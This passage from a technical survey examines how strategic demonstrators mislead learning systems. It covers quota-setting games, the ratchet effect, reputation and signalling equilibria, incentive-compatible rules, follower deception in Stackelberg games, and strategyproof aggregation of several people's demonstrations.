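When k is small, b/k exceeds the whole range and workers cluster at the slowest pace. Demonstrations are then close to cheap talk. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) proves a similar result for senders who have both a cheap-talk message and a message they lose utility by falsifying. As that loss shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to Crawford and Sobel's.

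*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theory assumes either that people can lie without penalty or that they cannot lie and can only withhold information. The second assumption fits evidence such as a medical certificate that only slow workers can get. All slow workers would present it, so the machine could safely treat anyone without one as fast. If a designer can find evidence of this sort, the machine no longer has to infer a worker's speed from the demonstration.

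### The ratchet effect

Fast workers sometimes hold back to avoid a higher quota. Workplace studies have documented this since at least Mathewson (1931), and salespeople have the same incentive when their employer bases next year's target on this year's sales. Economists call this well-studied problem the ratchet effect because good performance raises the target.

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, model a central planner who sets incentives for a firm, sees how much it produces and then revises the incentives. The firm underproduces to avoid a more demanding scheme later. In the model, the planner can't commit to a rule for revising the incentives, just as the machine couldn't commit to a quota rule.

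Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, find that the effect leads to much pooling. In their two-period model, no first-period incentive scheme has a separating equilibrium. This result is stronger than any in the quota game, where fast and slow workers separate if g is below 1.

The difference arises because Laffont and Tirole's agents can have any ability within a range and may quit after the first period. If first-period results revealed everyone's ability exactly, the employer would offer each agent just enough in the second period to keep them from leaving. An agent could then do better by posing as someone slightly less able, because the offer meant for that person would give the agent more than they need to stay. A bonus for good results would remove this incentive, but the slightly less able agent could then strain to earn the bonus and quit. When abilities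 are close together, agents lose so little by imitating each other that no scheme can prevent both kinds of imitation.

Laffont and Tirole also derive conditions for equilibria in which agents sort themselves into ranges of ability, much as Crawford and Sobel's senders do. A learner that estimates a continuous θ and will use it against the demonstrator may therefore be able to learn only the range θ falls in, even though demonstrations directly affect the demonstrator's payoff.

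### Reputation

Spence's job applicants signal once, and he sets aside people who return to the market often enough to invest in a reputation. But many demonstrators deal with the same learner every day. Kreps and Wilson, in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), and Milgrom and Roberts, in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), developed a theory of reputation by studying a firm that faces a series of possible competitors and fights the early ones to deter the rest.

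In a version of the game with quotas, the machine sets a high or low quota each morning. Slow workers always work slowly. On a high-quota day, a fast worker gets 1 less from working slowly than from working fast. A low-quota day gives a fast worker 2 more than working fast on a high-quota day, and it reveals nothing about the worker. The machine's payoff in this version depends on output, not on the worker's type. It gets 1 from a high quota if the worker works fast, −1 if the worker works slowly, and 0 from a low quota. It sets each quota based only on that day's payoff.

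If every worker is known to be fast, no worker can build a reputation for being slow. On the last day, a fast worker has no reason to work slowly. The day before, working slowly can't change what the machine expects, so there is no reason to do it then either. The same reasoning extends back to the first day, so the machine always sets the high quota.

Now suppose a few workers really are slow. On the last day, the machine sets the low quota only if the probability of "slow" is at least 1/2. Suppose that probability is 0.3 the day before. If the machine set the high quota then, fast workers would hide just often enough to raise the probability of "slow" after slow work to 1/2. Hidden fast workers would then be as common as slow ones, so the machine would see slow work with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The high quota would lose money on average, so the machine sets the low one. The high quota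 would break even if the probability of "slow" were 1/4.

Each extra day halves this threshold, to 1/8, 1/16 and so on. With seven days left it is 1/128, or about 0.8%. So if 1% of workers are slow and the job lasts 30 days, everyone gets a low quota for the first 24 days, although no one has demonstrated anything. An analyst who leaves that 1% out of the prior predicts the opposite.

The threshold falls because this machine's payoff depends on what the worker will do. If its payoff depended instead on matching the quota to the worker's type, as in the first example, it would wait until the probability of "slow" reached 1/2, however many days were left.

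### Beliefs after an unexpected demonstration

When 40% of workers are fast and all of them hide, nobody works fast. As at the toll booth, the analyst has to specify the machine's belief about anyone who does. The pooling equilibrium holds only if the machine would give that worker the high quota with high enough probability. Because the machine never observes fast work, experience won't correct a mistaken belief about it. As Spence notes, an employer's beliefs have to match the facts only for the signals it observes.

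This freedom can support strange equilibria. Suppose 40% of workers are still fast, but a low quota is now worth g = 3. Everyone works fast, and the machine sets the low quota because most workers are slow. If anyone worked slowly, the machine would infer that they were fast and give them the high quota. A slow worker therefore earns 0 + 3 = 3 by working fast and 2 by working slowly, so slow workers work fast to avoid being mistaken for fast workers. This is an equilibrium because nobody gains by deviating and every belief agrees with Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

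In 1987, Cho and Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion, a test that rejects such cases. It compares what each type earns in equilibrium with the most that type could earn from the unexpected demonstration. If a type would be worse off even under the learner's most favorable response, the learner should assign it zero probability, as long as some other type could gain. If a remaining type would then want to deviate, the equilibrium fails the test.

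In the strange equilibrium, a fast worker earns 3 + 3 = 6 and could get at most 2 + 3 = 5 by working slowly. A slow worker earns 3 and could also get up to 5 by working slowly, so only a slow worker could gain from it. If the machine sees slow work, it should therefore infer that the worker is slow and set the low quota. Slow workers would then stop straining.

The pooling equilibrium in which everyone works slowly passes the test. With g = 3, both types earn 5 in this equilibrium. Working fast could earn a fast worker up to 6 but a slow worker at most 3. Only a fast worker could gain by deviating, so the machine should conclude that anyone who works fast is a fast worker. It then sets the high quota, which leaves the fast worker with 3, so neither type deviates.

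The criterion assumes that a worker who deviates has thought through what the machine will conclude, and that the machine knows this. Someone who works slowly because of a sore back hasn't done this reasoning. If such non-strategic deviations are common, it's better to include them in the likelihood, as the Boltzmann rule does, so that Bayes' rule always applies.

### Computing equilibria in longer games

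A demonstrator who acts over many steps can base each action on the full history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the cooperative game, a coordinator avoided tracking histories by keeping only a belief about θ and prescribing an action for each type. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012) explain in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* why this approach fails when the players have different goals.

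Updating the belief requires knowing the prescription. Teammates follow the one they agreed on, but a player in a game can secretly follow another. The opponent keeps updating with the old prescription and forms a wrong belief, so the player who deviated can do better by tracking both the correct belief and the opponent's. A single belief therefore no longer summarises everything that matters. Zero-sum games still allow a recursion because all their equilibria have the same value, which the calculation can carry back to the previous stage. When interests partly conflict, a later stage may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the right move at the current stage depends on which equilibrium the players expect.

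Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues identify a class of games that backward induction can still solve. In these games, the belief that follows from public information does not depend on the players' strategies. This holds, for instance, if each player's private observations become public one step later. The method works back from the last step and solves a one-step game for each possible belief. If players may randomise, a finite game in this class always has an equilibrium that this method can find. The number of one-step games grows at most exponentially with the length of the game, while the number of complete strategies grows doubly exponentially.

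However, the condition excludes signalling, where the right inference from an action depends on the workers' strategy. When 60% of workers are fast, a worker who works slowly is actually slow with probability 1 if no fast workers hide their speed, 1/2 in equilibrium, and 0.4 if all the fast workers do. The method suits cases where the machine will learn a worker's speed the next day anyway, so the worker has no reason to hide it.

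Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, drop this condition. They look for structured equilibria, in which each player's action depends only on that player's current type and the public belief about everyone's type. A player may still deviate to any strategy, so a solution is a full perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

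The algorithm makes a backward pass, then a forward pass. In the quota game, the backward pass first solves the machine's decision for every belief. The machine sets the high quota if "fast" is more likely and the low quota if "slow" is. At a belief of exactly 1/2, it can set either quota or randomize between them. The algorithm then looks for a prescription for the worker that is optimal for each type, given that the machine updates its belief using that same prescription. The prescription appears in the equation twice, as the worker's choice and as the machine's likelihood. Fixing the likelihood solves the problem of secret deviations, because the machine's belief no longer depends on what the worker privately decides to do. The forward pass starts from the prior and uses these solutions to fill in the strategies and beliefs for each history.

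The equation doesn't always have a solution. If the machine always broke the tie at a belief of 1/2 by choosing the low quota, every fast worker would want to hide whenever the belief reached that point, and if it always chose the high quota, none would. Hiding with probability 2/3 is optimal only if the machine chooses each quota half the time. The algorithm therefore has to try different ways of breaking ties at the later stage before it can solve the earlier one.

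Unexpected demonstrations are a problem here too. By default, the method leaves the belief unchanged after an action that should never occur in equilibrium. Suppose 40% of workers are fast and g = 2. If everyone works slowly and one person works fast, the machine would still assign a higher probability to "slow" and set the low quota. That person would earn 3 + 2 = 5 instead of 4, so pooling is no longer an equilibrium. No other equilibrium replaces it, so the algorithm would find none. Pooling becomes an equilibrium again if the machine treats fast work as a sign of a fast worker. Vasal and colleagues point out that changing the default changes the set of equilibria, and they name the intuitive criterion as the best-known alternative.

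Every finite game of this kind has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but Vasal and colleagues note that a structured one isn't guaranteed. They give sufficient conditions for one step of the calculation and a way to search when those conditions fail. With two players, two types each and two actions, the search has 81 cases, since each type of each player either never takes a given action, always takes it or mixes. With two actions, the number of cases is 3 to the power of the total number of types, so a single demonstrator with ten types gives 59,049 cases for each belief. *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (2020) addresses whether structured equilibria exist.

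Even when the method finds an equilibrium, it may miss others. *Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2014) shows that, under certain conditions, games whose players have quadratic costs have exactly one equilibrium based on the public belief. It also gives an example of a game with other Nash equilibria that aren't of this type. An analyst who uses these methods to predict a demonstrator's behaviour therefore gets one consistent prediction, but may need other evidence to decide whether people play that way.

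Vasal and colleagues test their method on two players who decide in each round whether to pay for something that benefits both. Each player gains 1 if at least one of them pays. Paying costs 0.2 or 1.2, depending on the player's private type. When players give little weight to future rounds, those with the high cost never pay. When they give future rounds more weight, a low-cost player sometimes refuses to pay in order to look like a high-cost one, so that the other will pay. But high-cost players also sometimes pay, at an immediate loss of 0.2, because this helps the two players coordinate.

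In simulations with a discount factor of 0.95, the players almost always learned each other's types within a few rounds, even if they started with wrong beliefs. A low-cost player averaged between 0.865 and 0.894 per round. Two such players could average 0.9 if exactly one of them paid each time, and at most 0.81 if they acted independently. So the incentive to mislead did much less harm here than in the quota game, where a fast worker never gains from others learning that it is fast.

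## Setting the learner's rule so that misleading does not pay

Without commitment, the machine in the quota game was correct for 60% of workers, no better than if it had set high quotas for everyone. Its owner can improve on this by announcing a rule before anyone demonstrates and then keeping to it. Ideally, the rule is incentive-compatible, meaning that no demonstrator gains by demonstrating anything other than their true preference.

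### An announced rule for the quota game

As before, 60% of workers are fast. A fast worker gets 3 from working fast and 2 from working slowly, while a slow worker gets 0 from working fast and 2 from working slowly. To both types, a low quota is worth g = 2 more than a high one. The owner announces that anyone who works fast will get the high quota, and that anyone who works slowly will get the low quota with probability 1/2 and the high one otherwise.

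A fast worker who hides now expects 2 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, which is what they get by working fast, so they gain nothing by hiding. A slow worker expects 3 from working slowly and 0 from working fast. If both types show their real pace, the machine is right about every fast worker and half the slow ones:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8

Lowering the probability to 0.49 gives fast workers a definite reason to be honest and reduces the share of correct quotas by only 0.004.

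The machine used these same probabilities in the equilibrium without commitment, and each type of worker still earns 3. The gain comes entirely from fast workers no longer hiding that they are fast.

No other rule does better with these numbers. Let x be the probability of a low quota after fast work and y the probability after slow work. Fast workers are honest only if 3 + 2x is at least 2 + 2y, so y can exceed x by at most 1/2. The machine is then right with probability 0.6(1 − x) + 0.4y, which reaches its maximum of 0.8 at x = 0 and y = 1/2. If all fast workers work slowly instead, every demonstration is slow and the machine is right with probability at most 0.6.

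When only 40% of workers are fast, the same condition leads to a different rule. Slow work always earns the low quota, and workers who work fast get it half the time, as a reward for not hiding their speed. The machine again assigns the right quota 80% of the time, compared with 60% in the pooling equilibrium. In both versions, all the wrong quotas go to the rarer type. In the first version this is hard on slow workers, who get a high quota half the time even though they hid nothing.

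### Keeping to a rule that looks wrong

Once fast workers are honest, slow work proves that a worker is slow. The machine must still give workers who work slowly the high quota half the time. If it always acted on its best inference and gave them the low quota, as the machine without commitment does, it would be right about all the current workers, but fast workers who expected this would start working slowly to hide their speed.

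Suppose workers think the owner will keep to the rule with probability c, and will otherwise give everyone who works slowly a low quota. A fast worker then stays honest only if

cy + (1 − c) ≤ 1/2, so y ≤ 1 − 1/(2c)

At c = 0.8, the owner can promise a low quota after slow work with probability at most 0.375, and the machine is right 75% of the time even though it follows the announced rule. At c = 0.6, it is right 67% of the time. If workers think the owner is as likely to break the rule as to keep it, announcing it has no effect.

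Workers have good reason to doubt a coin toss they can't see, and in some settings a coin toss isn't an option. Araldo and colleagues, for example, restrict their regulator to fixed incentives because they think the public would not accept a government that paid people at random. The owner can avoid both problems by giving everyone who works slowly a low quota in half of the weeks. This is worth the same to the workers as a coin toss, and they can check whether it happens.

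### Making a false demonstration cost more or earn less

A fast worker who hides loses k. The highest probability of a low quota that keeps fast workers honest is k/g, capped at 1. When k is at most g, the machine is then right with probability 0.6 + 0.4k/g. A designer who finds the announced rule's error rate too high can try to raise k or lower g.

| Change to the game | Loss from hiding | Present value of the low quota | Share of correct quotas |
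| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Demonstration lasts a day and a half | 1.5 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Quota lasts three quarters as long | 1 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| Quota starts three days late, and each day's delay reduces its value to the worker by 10% | 1 | 1.46 | 0.87 |

Lengthening the demonstration works well here because the machine sees each worker's speed perfectly. When a learner classifies people from noisy choices, more observations help the learner but also make a false profile more convincing. Araldo and colleagues' upper limit on the gain from manipulation reflects both effects. Let R be the difference in value to the demonstrator between the best and worst incentives on offer, and let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the incentives that follow false behaviour differ statistically from those that follow honest behaviour. The gain in any round is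 at most R√(D/2). D can grow with each choice the regulator sees, but at most in proportion to the number of choices.

It follows that faking can't pay in round t as long as

t < 1 + (2/D₁)(c/R)²

where c is now the least that faking costs in a round and D₁ is the most that one choice can add to D. If c is half of R and D₁ is 0.05, faking loses money in each of the first ten rounds. In the London simulation, the regulator's best offers for cycling were nothing to people who already liked cycling, £0.10 to those who preferred public transport and £0.90 to those who preferred driving. A cyclist who wanted the £0.90 had to keep choosing like a driver, which cost more than it earned. The result reversed when the regulator accepted a claimed profile at once.

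This limit is based on the gain and loss within a single round, so a patient person might still accept ten bad rounds in exchange for a hundred good ones. Araldo and colleagues also assume that a manipulator picks one false profile and imitates it throughout. They argue that this is realistic for people, but it is less realistic for a company with its own software.

The owner can lower the stakes by using each demonstration for less time. If quotas last slightly less than half as long, g falls below 1 and nobody hides. The owner can then ask for a second demonstration to set the next quota, but the machine has to discard the first. If it carries its conclusion over, hiding on the first day can still earn a low quota for the whole period, and the ratchet effect returns.

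A demonstrator's impatience helps the learner because a false demonstration loses reward now and gains it only later. This is why the seller studied by Amin and colleagues could cope with an impatient buyer but not with a fully patient one. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) uses this impatience by delaying the learner's response. If a fast worker's valuation of a reward falls by 10% with each day of waiting, a low quota worth 2 that starts seven days late is worth 2 × 0.9⁷ = 0.96 today, less than the 1 the worker loses by hiding. If the low quota is worth 4, the delay must be 14 days. The required delay grows only with the logarithm of the quota's value, so it takes up a small part of a long relationship.

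In Wu and colleagues' model, the agent's type changes at random from round to round, and the learner sees only its own reward and the type that the agent reports. It doesn't know the agent's reward function, actions or discount factor. Their algorithm combines the delay with a search that narrows down the agent's preferences from the reports, and its total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. The drawback of a delay in the quota game is that the machine has to set quotas without the demonstration until the delay ends. Even a long delay won't help if the demonstrator is as patient as the learner.

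### When the demonstrator can distort only so much

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, ask how much a learner loses when the demonstrator has a limited budget for distortion. The demonstrator has a private number ζ. In each round, the learner announces an incentive based on its estimate of ζ, then observes the demonstrator's action with noise. The demonstrator wants the estimate to differ from ζ, and in one example it prefers an estimate of 3ζ. To shift the estimate, it departs from the action that would be best for that round alone. The budget C limits a constant times the expected sum of the squared departures over all T rounds.

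They prove that the learner's worst-case regret is of the order of

max{log T, min{C, T}}

If the budget stays fixed however long the interaction lasts, regret grows only with the logarithm of T, as it would with an honest demonstrator. If the budget grows as √T, so does the regret, and if the budget grows in proportion to T, the learner loses a constant amount per round. A simple method achieves these rates by averaging past observations after correcting for the effect of its own incentives, and it doesn't need to know the budget.

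The proof that no estimator has a better rate relies on imitation. If the learner could accurately tell apart two demonstrators with close values of ζ, one of them would benefit from acting like the other, because the learner would then settle on an estimate that the imitator prefers. Accuracy therefore creates the incentive to lie, just as full trust in slow work did in the quota game. Güçlü and colleagues hold the form of the incentive fixed and vary only how the learner estimates ζ, so their result doesn't rule out doing better with a different incentive, which is how the owner improved the quota game.

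Manipulation can even reduce the learner's regret. In another example, the learner uses a crude method whose estimate averages about 0.46ζ. A demonstrator with a very small budget raises this to 0.48ζ, which is closer to the true value. By the paper's formula, regret then falls by about 0.3%, but with a larger budget it rises by about 6%. A designer who noticed the bias would do much better to correct it than to rely on manipulation.

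### A follower who fakes its payoffs

The owner could design the quota rule because they knew what each type of worker stood to gain and lose. A leader who has to learn this from the follower's responses is easier to fool. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, give an example with one guard and two sites. The attacker knows how often the guard is at each site and attacks one of the sites. If the attack succeeds, the attacker gains 3 at site A or 1 at site B, and the defender loses 1 at either site. If it fails, both get 0.

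A defender who knows these payoffs puts the guard at A three quarters of the time. The attacker then expects a payoff of 3/4 from either site and, under the usual tie-breaking assumption, attacks A. The defender loses 1/4 on average.

Now suppose the defender learns the payoffs by trying out schedules and watching which site the attacker picks. The attacker responds throughout as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that the sites are equally attractive and splits the guard's time equally. The attacker still attacks A, but now gains 3/2, and the defender loses 1/2. An attacker who really valued A at 1 would find both sites equally good, so attacking A is consistent with the pretence.

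Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, an attacker can always do best by leading the defender to her maximin strategy, the one that guarantees her the most whatever the attacker wants. She could have computed that strategy without observing anyone. Birmpas and colleagues find a similar limit in general Stackelberg games. If the leader learns only from best responses, the follower can steer her to any outcome that gives her at least her maximin payoff. He does this by responding to every other strategy in the way that is worst for her, so the outcome he wants looks like the best she can get. In their two-by-two example, her maximin payoff is zero, which is why the follower could leave her with nothing.

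These results require the players' interests to conflict, since a follower who wants what the leader wants has no reason to fake anything. The follower must also be able to pass for a wide range of types, and must keep acting as the false type after the leader has settled on a strategy. Gan and colleagues require this last condition, but they ignore what both sides gain and lose while the leader is learning, reasoning that learning is quick compared with what follows. Araldo and colleagues' objection about what the follower loses by pretending applies more the longer learning takes.

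The most important condition is that the leader plays whatever strategy looks optimal for the type she has inferred. Gan and colleagues propose that she instead commit to a policy, a rule that sets what she will do for each type she might infer. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* takes the same approach, with the leader choosing the policy that has the best expected result given that each follower will imitate whichever type suits him.

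Suppose A is worth either 3 or 1 to the attacker, and the defender knows these are the only possibilities. If she infers 3, she splits the guard's time 0.75 to 0.25, as before. If she infers 1, she has the guard spend 0.5 of the time at A but only 0.49 at B. An attacker who claims that A is worth 1 must then attack B to be consistent with that claim, and he gains 0.51. An attacker who values A at 3 gets 0.75 by being honest, so he no longer lies. The defender's loss falls from 0.50 to 0.25 against the attacker who values A at 3, and rises from 0.50 to 0.51 against the one who values it at 1. As in the quota game, she does slightly worse than she could against a type she has correctly identified, so that other types don't imitate it.

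If the defender took 0.01 off B's protection in every case, the honest attacker who values A at 3 would switch to B, and she would lose 0.76. If the attacker can claim any value for A, he can claim 1.01 and get nearly 3/2, so she needs a policy that covers all possible claims. Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy by a quality measure they propose, and a simpler method for cases where the set of types is infinite or unknown. The simpler method uses ideas from models of people who choose imperfectly, so the defender gains by not optimising exactly. In randomly generated games, both methods did much better than ignoring the manipulation.

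### Choosing what to observe

Designers can also choose the situations in which they watch the demonstrator. Suppose a ranger wants to keep a poacher out of the north of a reserve. To a cautious poacher, the north is worth 4 on days without a patrol and 0 on days with one. To a reckless poacher, it is worth 2 either way. The south is worth 1 to both. If the ranger patrols the north on half the days, at random, the north is worth 2 on average to both poachers. With a Boltzmann likelihood and β = 1, each goes north with probability 0.731, so the ranger can't tell them apart even with years of records. If she patrols the north every day for a while, the cautious poacher's probability of going north drops to 0.269, while the reckless poacher's stays at 0.731.

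The ranger doesn't need to know everything about the poacher's reward. For example, it makes no difference to her if every option is worth 1 more to the poacher than she thinks. Under the standard that Bergerault and colleagues call strategic identifiability, a learned reward is good enough if the leader's best policy for it is also nearly the best for the true reward. This is a weaker requirement than recovering the reward exactly, and it's more useful to a designer, who can ignore differences that affect no decision.

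Their algorithm starts with a warm-up phase that uses a mix of policies computed in advance. It then repeatedly finds the most likely reward given all responses so far and picks the policy whose response should reveal the most about what is still uncertain. The leader's loss shrinks at the square-root rate described earlier, which they prove no algorithm can beat in the worst case. However, this guarantee requires a long warm-up, whose length grows exponentially with how strongly the follower's choices respond to payoffs. The algorithm can also run with a shorter warm-up or none. In 50 simulated runs of an anti-poaching task, it roughly matched or beat every alternative, including some that had the unrealistic advantage of observing play at a known equilibrium.

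The planner in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) also mixes learning with acting. It sets payments or taxes for agents whose costs it doesn't know, alternating between incentives meant to reveal those costs and incentives that are best given the current estimate. The estimation error falls in proportion to one over the square root of time, and the average squared shortfall from the social optimum goes to zero.

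In both papers, the followers respond honestly to whatever policy or incentive is in force. But a cautious poacher who understood the ranger's trial could go north during it to seem reckless, hoping that she would then stop patrolling there. If we ignore noise, he would lose 1 on each day of the trial and gain 3 on each later day without a patrol. Length alone would deter him only if the trial lasted three times as long as the later period whose patrols it was meant to inform. When demonstrators may be strategic, the designer should therefore look for tests that separate honest types and also make a demonstrator lose more by faking than he gains.

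### When strategic responses reveal causes

People who respond to the learner's rule sometimes help the learner without meaning to. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) considers a university that predicts students' success from their school grades and the car their parents drive to the open day. In old records both predict success, but only grades affect it. If the university gives weight to cars, families will rent expensive ones and cars will stop predicting success. Students will respond to weight on grades by studying more, and will do better at university as a result. Each time the university refits its formula to the new data, it shifts weight from cars to grades.

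In their model, people arrive one at a time, see the current weights, and change whichever variable raises their score most within their budget. The learner later sees each person's true outcome and refits the weights after each batch of people. It can learn accurate weights only for variables that enough people have changed, so it has to make sure enough people change each one.

Ordinary refitting may not achieve this. Suppose each unit of one variable raises the true outcome by 1 and each unit of a second raises it by 2. Everyone starts at zero on both, and each person can raise one of them by one unit. If the initial weight on the first variable is larger, everyone raises that one, and the data contain no information about the second. Many statistical programs choose the smallest weights that fit, which sets the second weight to zero, so nobody ever raises the more valuable variable. Bechavod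 and colleagues instead put a large weight on variables that nobody has raised yet. They prove that the learner then recovers all the weights, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of people if the batches are large enough. Some people will waste effort on useless variables along the way.

The result rests on strong assumptions. The outcome must be a linear function of the variables, and changing one variable must not affect another. People must change the variables themselves, not just their measured values. If someone cheats in an exam, their score rises without their knowing any more, and the learner would wrongly conclude that exam results don't matter. Each person must also respond only to the current weights and have no reason to influence later ones. Most importantly, the learner must eventually see the true outcome. A machine could use this method if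 it later found out how fast each worker really was, but not if it never observed θ.

### A checklist for judging an analysis

The following checks apply to any analysis of a single strategic demonstrator. The figures are for the announced quota rule with g = 2, 60% fast workers, and a low quota half the time after slow work.

- Change the prior. The condition that keeps fast workers honest doesn't depend on how many there are, so they stay honest even if the owner has the proportions wrong. Accuracy does suffer. If only 40% are fast, this rule is right 70% of the time and the best rule 80%. Check for missing types as well, since in the reputation game 1% of workers changed the prediction for everyone.

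- Change α, the demonstration weight. It is 1/3 here. If a low quota is really worth 3, α is 1/4, and a fast worker can earn 3.5 by hiding. All of them then hide, and the machine is right only half the time, which is worse than ignoring the demonstrations. If the owner makes the opposite mistake and designs the rule for g = 3 when g is 2, the machine is still right 73% of the time. When the stakes are uncertain, it's safer to assume that they are high.

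- Ask what the learner would gain by breaking its rule, and who would notice. Here it could be right about all the slow workers instead of half. If the owner can retrain the machine on recent demonstrations without telling anyone, treat the game as one without commitment.

- Look for other equilibria. At a probability of exactly 1/2, fast workers lose nothing by hiding, and if they all do, the machine is right 50% of the time instead of 80%. Judge an announced rule by the worst of the demonstrator's best responses, or adjust it until only one is left. If the learner can't commit, check which beliefs after unexpected demonstrations hold the equilibrium together.

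- Find the best deviation against the rule as deployed, which may differ from the rule in the analysis. Suppose the owner extends the demonstration to three days so that hiding loses 3, but the software keeps only the latest recording. A fast worker can work fast for two days and hide on the third, losing 1 and gaining up to 2. If the rule is too complicated to work through by hand, train a simulated demonstrator to exploit it. A profitable deviation proves that the rule fails, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that it is safe.

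## Learning from several people who want different things

In the quota game, each worker got their own quota, so one worker's pace didn't affect anyone else's quota. But many learners have to make a single decision for a group. Suppose Ana and Ben share an office whose heating dial runs from 0 to 1. Ana likes it at 0.4 and Ben at 0.8. Each first works there alone and sets the dial, and a learner then sets it for the days when both are in. Each person's loss on any day is the squared distance between the dial and their ideal setting.

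The setting with the smallest total loss on a shared day is the average of the two ideals, 0.6. A learner that maximises total welfare and assumes both demonstrations are honest will average them, which gives Ana a reason to set the dial too low. Suppose both phases count equally, so the demonstration weight α is 1/2, and Ben honestly shows 0.8. If Ana shows 0.32 instead of 0.4, she is slightly cold while alone, but the shared setting drops from 0.6 to 0.56 and her loss falls from 0.020 to 0.016. Ben similarly has a reason to set the dial too high.

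### How far people exaggerate

Write tᵢ for person i's ideal setting, dᵢ for the setting they show, and m for the average of all N demonstrations. Person i picks dᵢ to minimise

α(dᵢ − tᵢ)² + (1 − α)(m − tᵢ)²

Raising dᵢ by one unit raises m by only 1/N, so at the minimum

dᵢ − tᵢ = [(1 − α)/(αN)] × (tᵢ − m)

People exaggerate in proportion to how far the average is from what they want. With α = 1/2 and N = 2, the factor in brackets is 1/2. Adding the two people's equations gives m = 0.6, so Ana shows 0.3 and Ben shows 0.9. Their exaggerations cancel, so the learner picks the same setting it would have picked if both had been honest. But each of them loses 0.025 instead of 0.020, because exaggerating made them uncomfortable while they were alone.

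The exaggerations stop cancelling once someone reaches the end of the dial, which Ben does when α falls to 1/3. Below that, only Ana can exaggerate further, so the shared setting starts to drop. If demonstrations carry no penalty (α = 0), Ana shows 0, Ben shows 1, and the learner picks 0.5. Their total loss on a shared day rises from 0.08 to 0.10. The learner also can't tell how much they disagree, since they would show the same settings if they wanted 0.1 and 0.9.

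Exaggeration becomes less of a problem as the group grows, as long as α is above zero. With 100 people and α = 1/2, each exaggerates by only 1% of their distance from the average, because one person hardly moves the average but still bears all the discomfort of showing a false setting. With α = 0, larger groups don't help, and anyone who finds the shared setting too cold still shows 1.

### Using the median

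Suppose Cem, who likes the dial at 0.5, joins the office, and the learner uses the median of the three demonstrations. If everyone is honest, it picks 0.5. Ben can't raise the median, because it stays at 0.5 whatever he shows above that, and showing less could only lower it. For the same reason, Ana can't lower it, and Cem already has the setting he wants. Nobody gains by lying, even with α = 0. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) credits this property of the median to Hervé Moulin's 1980 work.

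The median rule works if everyone's preferences have a single peak, meaning each person likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. Suppose Ben likes 0.8 best but prefers 0.4 to 0.5, because he would rather be cold enough to wear his coat than lukewarm. He can then move the median to 0.4 by showing 0.

The median also ignores how far people are from the middle. With honest demonstrations, the total loss is 0.087 with the average and 0.100 with the median. But if people can demonstrate anything without penalty, they won't demonstrate honestly under averaging. The three people would show 0, 0.5 and 1, which average to 0.5. The median gives the same result, so switching to it loses nothing in this case.

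### Assistance games with several principals

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* states the general problem, in which a robot serves N people, the principals, who each have a private reward function. The robot infers what they want from their demonstrations, then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person's payoff again combines demonstration and deployment with the weight α. Unlike in the cooperative game with one person, the robot and each person have different goals, because each person wants to maximise their own reward rather than the total.

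The paper calls a rule straightforward if each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Averaging isn't straightforward, because Ana's best setting depends on what Ben shows. Two theorems by Allan Gibbard imply that very few rules are straightforward. His 1973 theorem covers rules without randomness. Such a rule can be straightforward only if it is a dictatorship, in which one person decides, or allows only two outcomes. His 1978 theorem covers lotteries, which can be straightforward only if they are random mixtures of rules that allow only two outcomes and rules that let one person choose alone from a list of lotteries. Fickinger and colleagues treat each demonstration as a vote, so both theorems apply to learning from several people.

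Gibbard's voters care only about the outcome, but demonstrators also earn reward while demonstrating. Applying the 1973 theorem therefore requires α to be small enough that what people gain or lose in the demonstration can't outweigh the difference between outcomes. The theorems also assume that people may have any preferences. They don't rule out the median rule, which isn't a dictatorship and allows many outcomes, because it only has to work for preferences with a single peak. In their later paper on collegial mechanisms, Fickinger and colleagues argue that this exception doesn't cover most real tasks, because reward functions can have several peaks.

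### Misleading a robot that pools demonstrations

Their test case is a robot that pools everyone's trajectories and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them. This method matches the average of the demonstrated feature totals, so the robot averages much as the heating learner does. Let φ\* be the feature totals that person i wants the robot to produce. To get the average there, they would have to demonstrate

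φᵢ = Nφ\* − (sum of everyone else's feature totals)

In the office, Ben would have to show 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2. The dial stops at 1, so he shows 1. In a task with many steps, the set of possible trajectories imposes the limits. A solver therefore looks for the possible trajectory that best balances the person's own reward against distance from the target totals.

Fickinger and colleagues ran it on a 5 × 6 grid with three features and 40 steps. Two people each gave one trajectory, and the second person's reward parameter was (0.9, 1, 0). The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the first person's parameter was (1, 0, 0), but when it was (0, 0, 1), the solver found a demonstration that did better than the honest one.

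The likely reason is that both people in the first pairing value the first feature, so the partner's demonstration already draws the robot towards something the second person likes. In the other pairing, the partner draws it towards a feature worth nothing to the second person, who then has to overstate their own tastes to compensate. A single case where lying helps proves that the rule isn't straightforward. We can't tell from this experiment how often lying helps, since it covers only two partners and the solver uses feature totals as a stand-in for what the robot will do.

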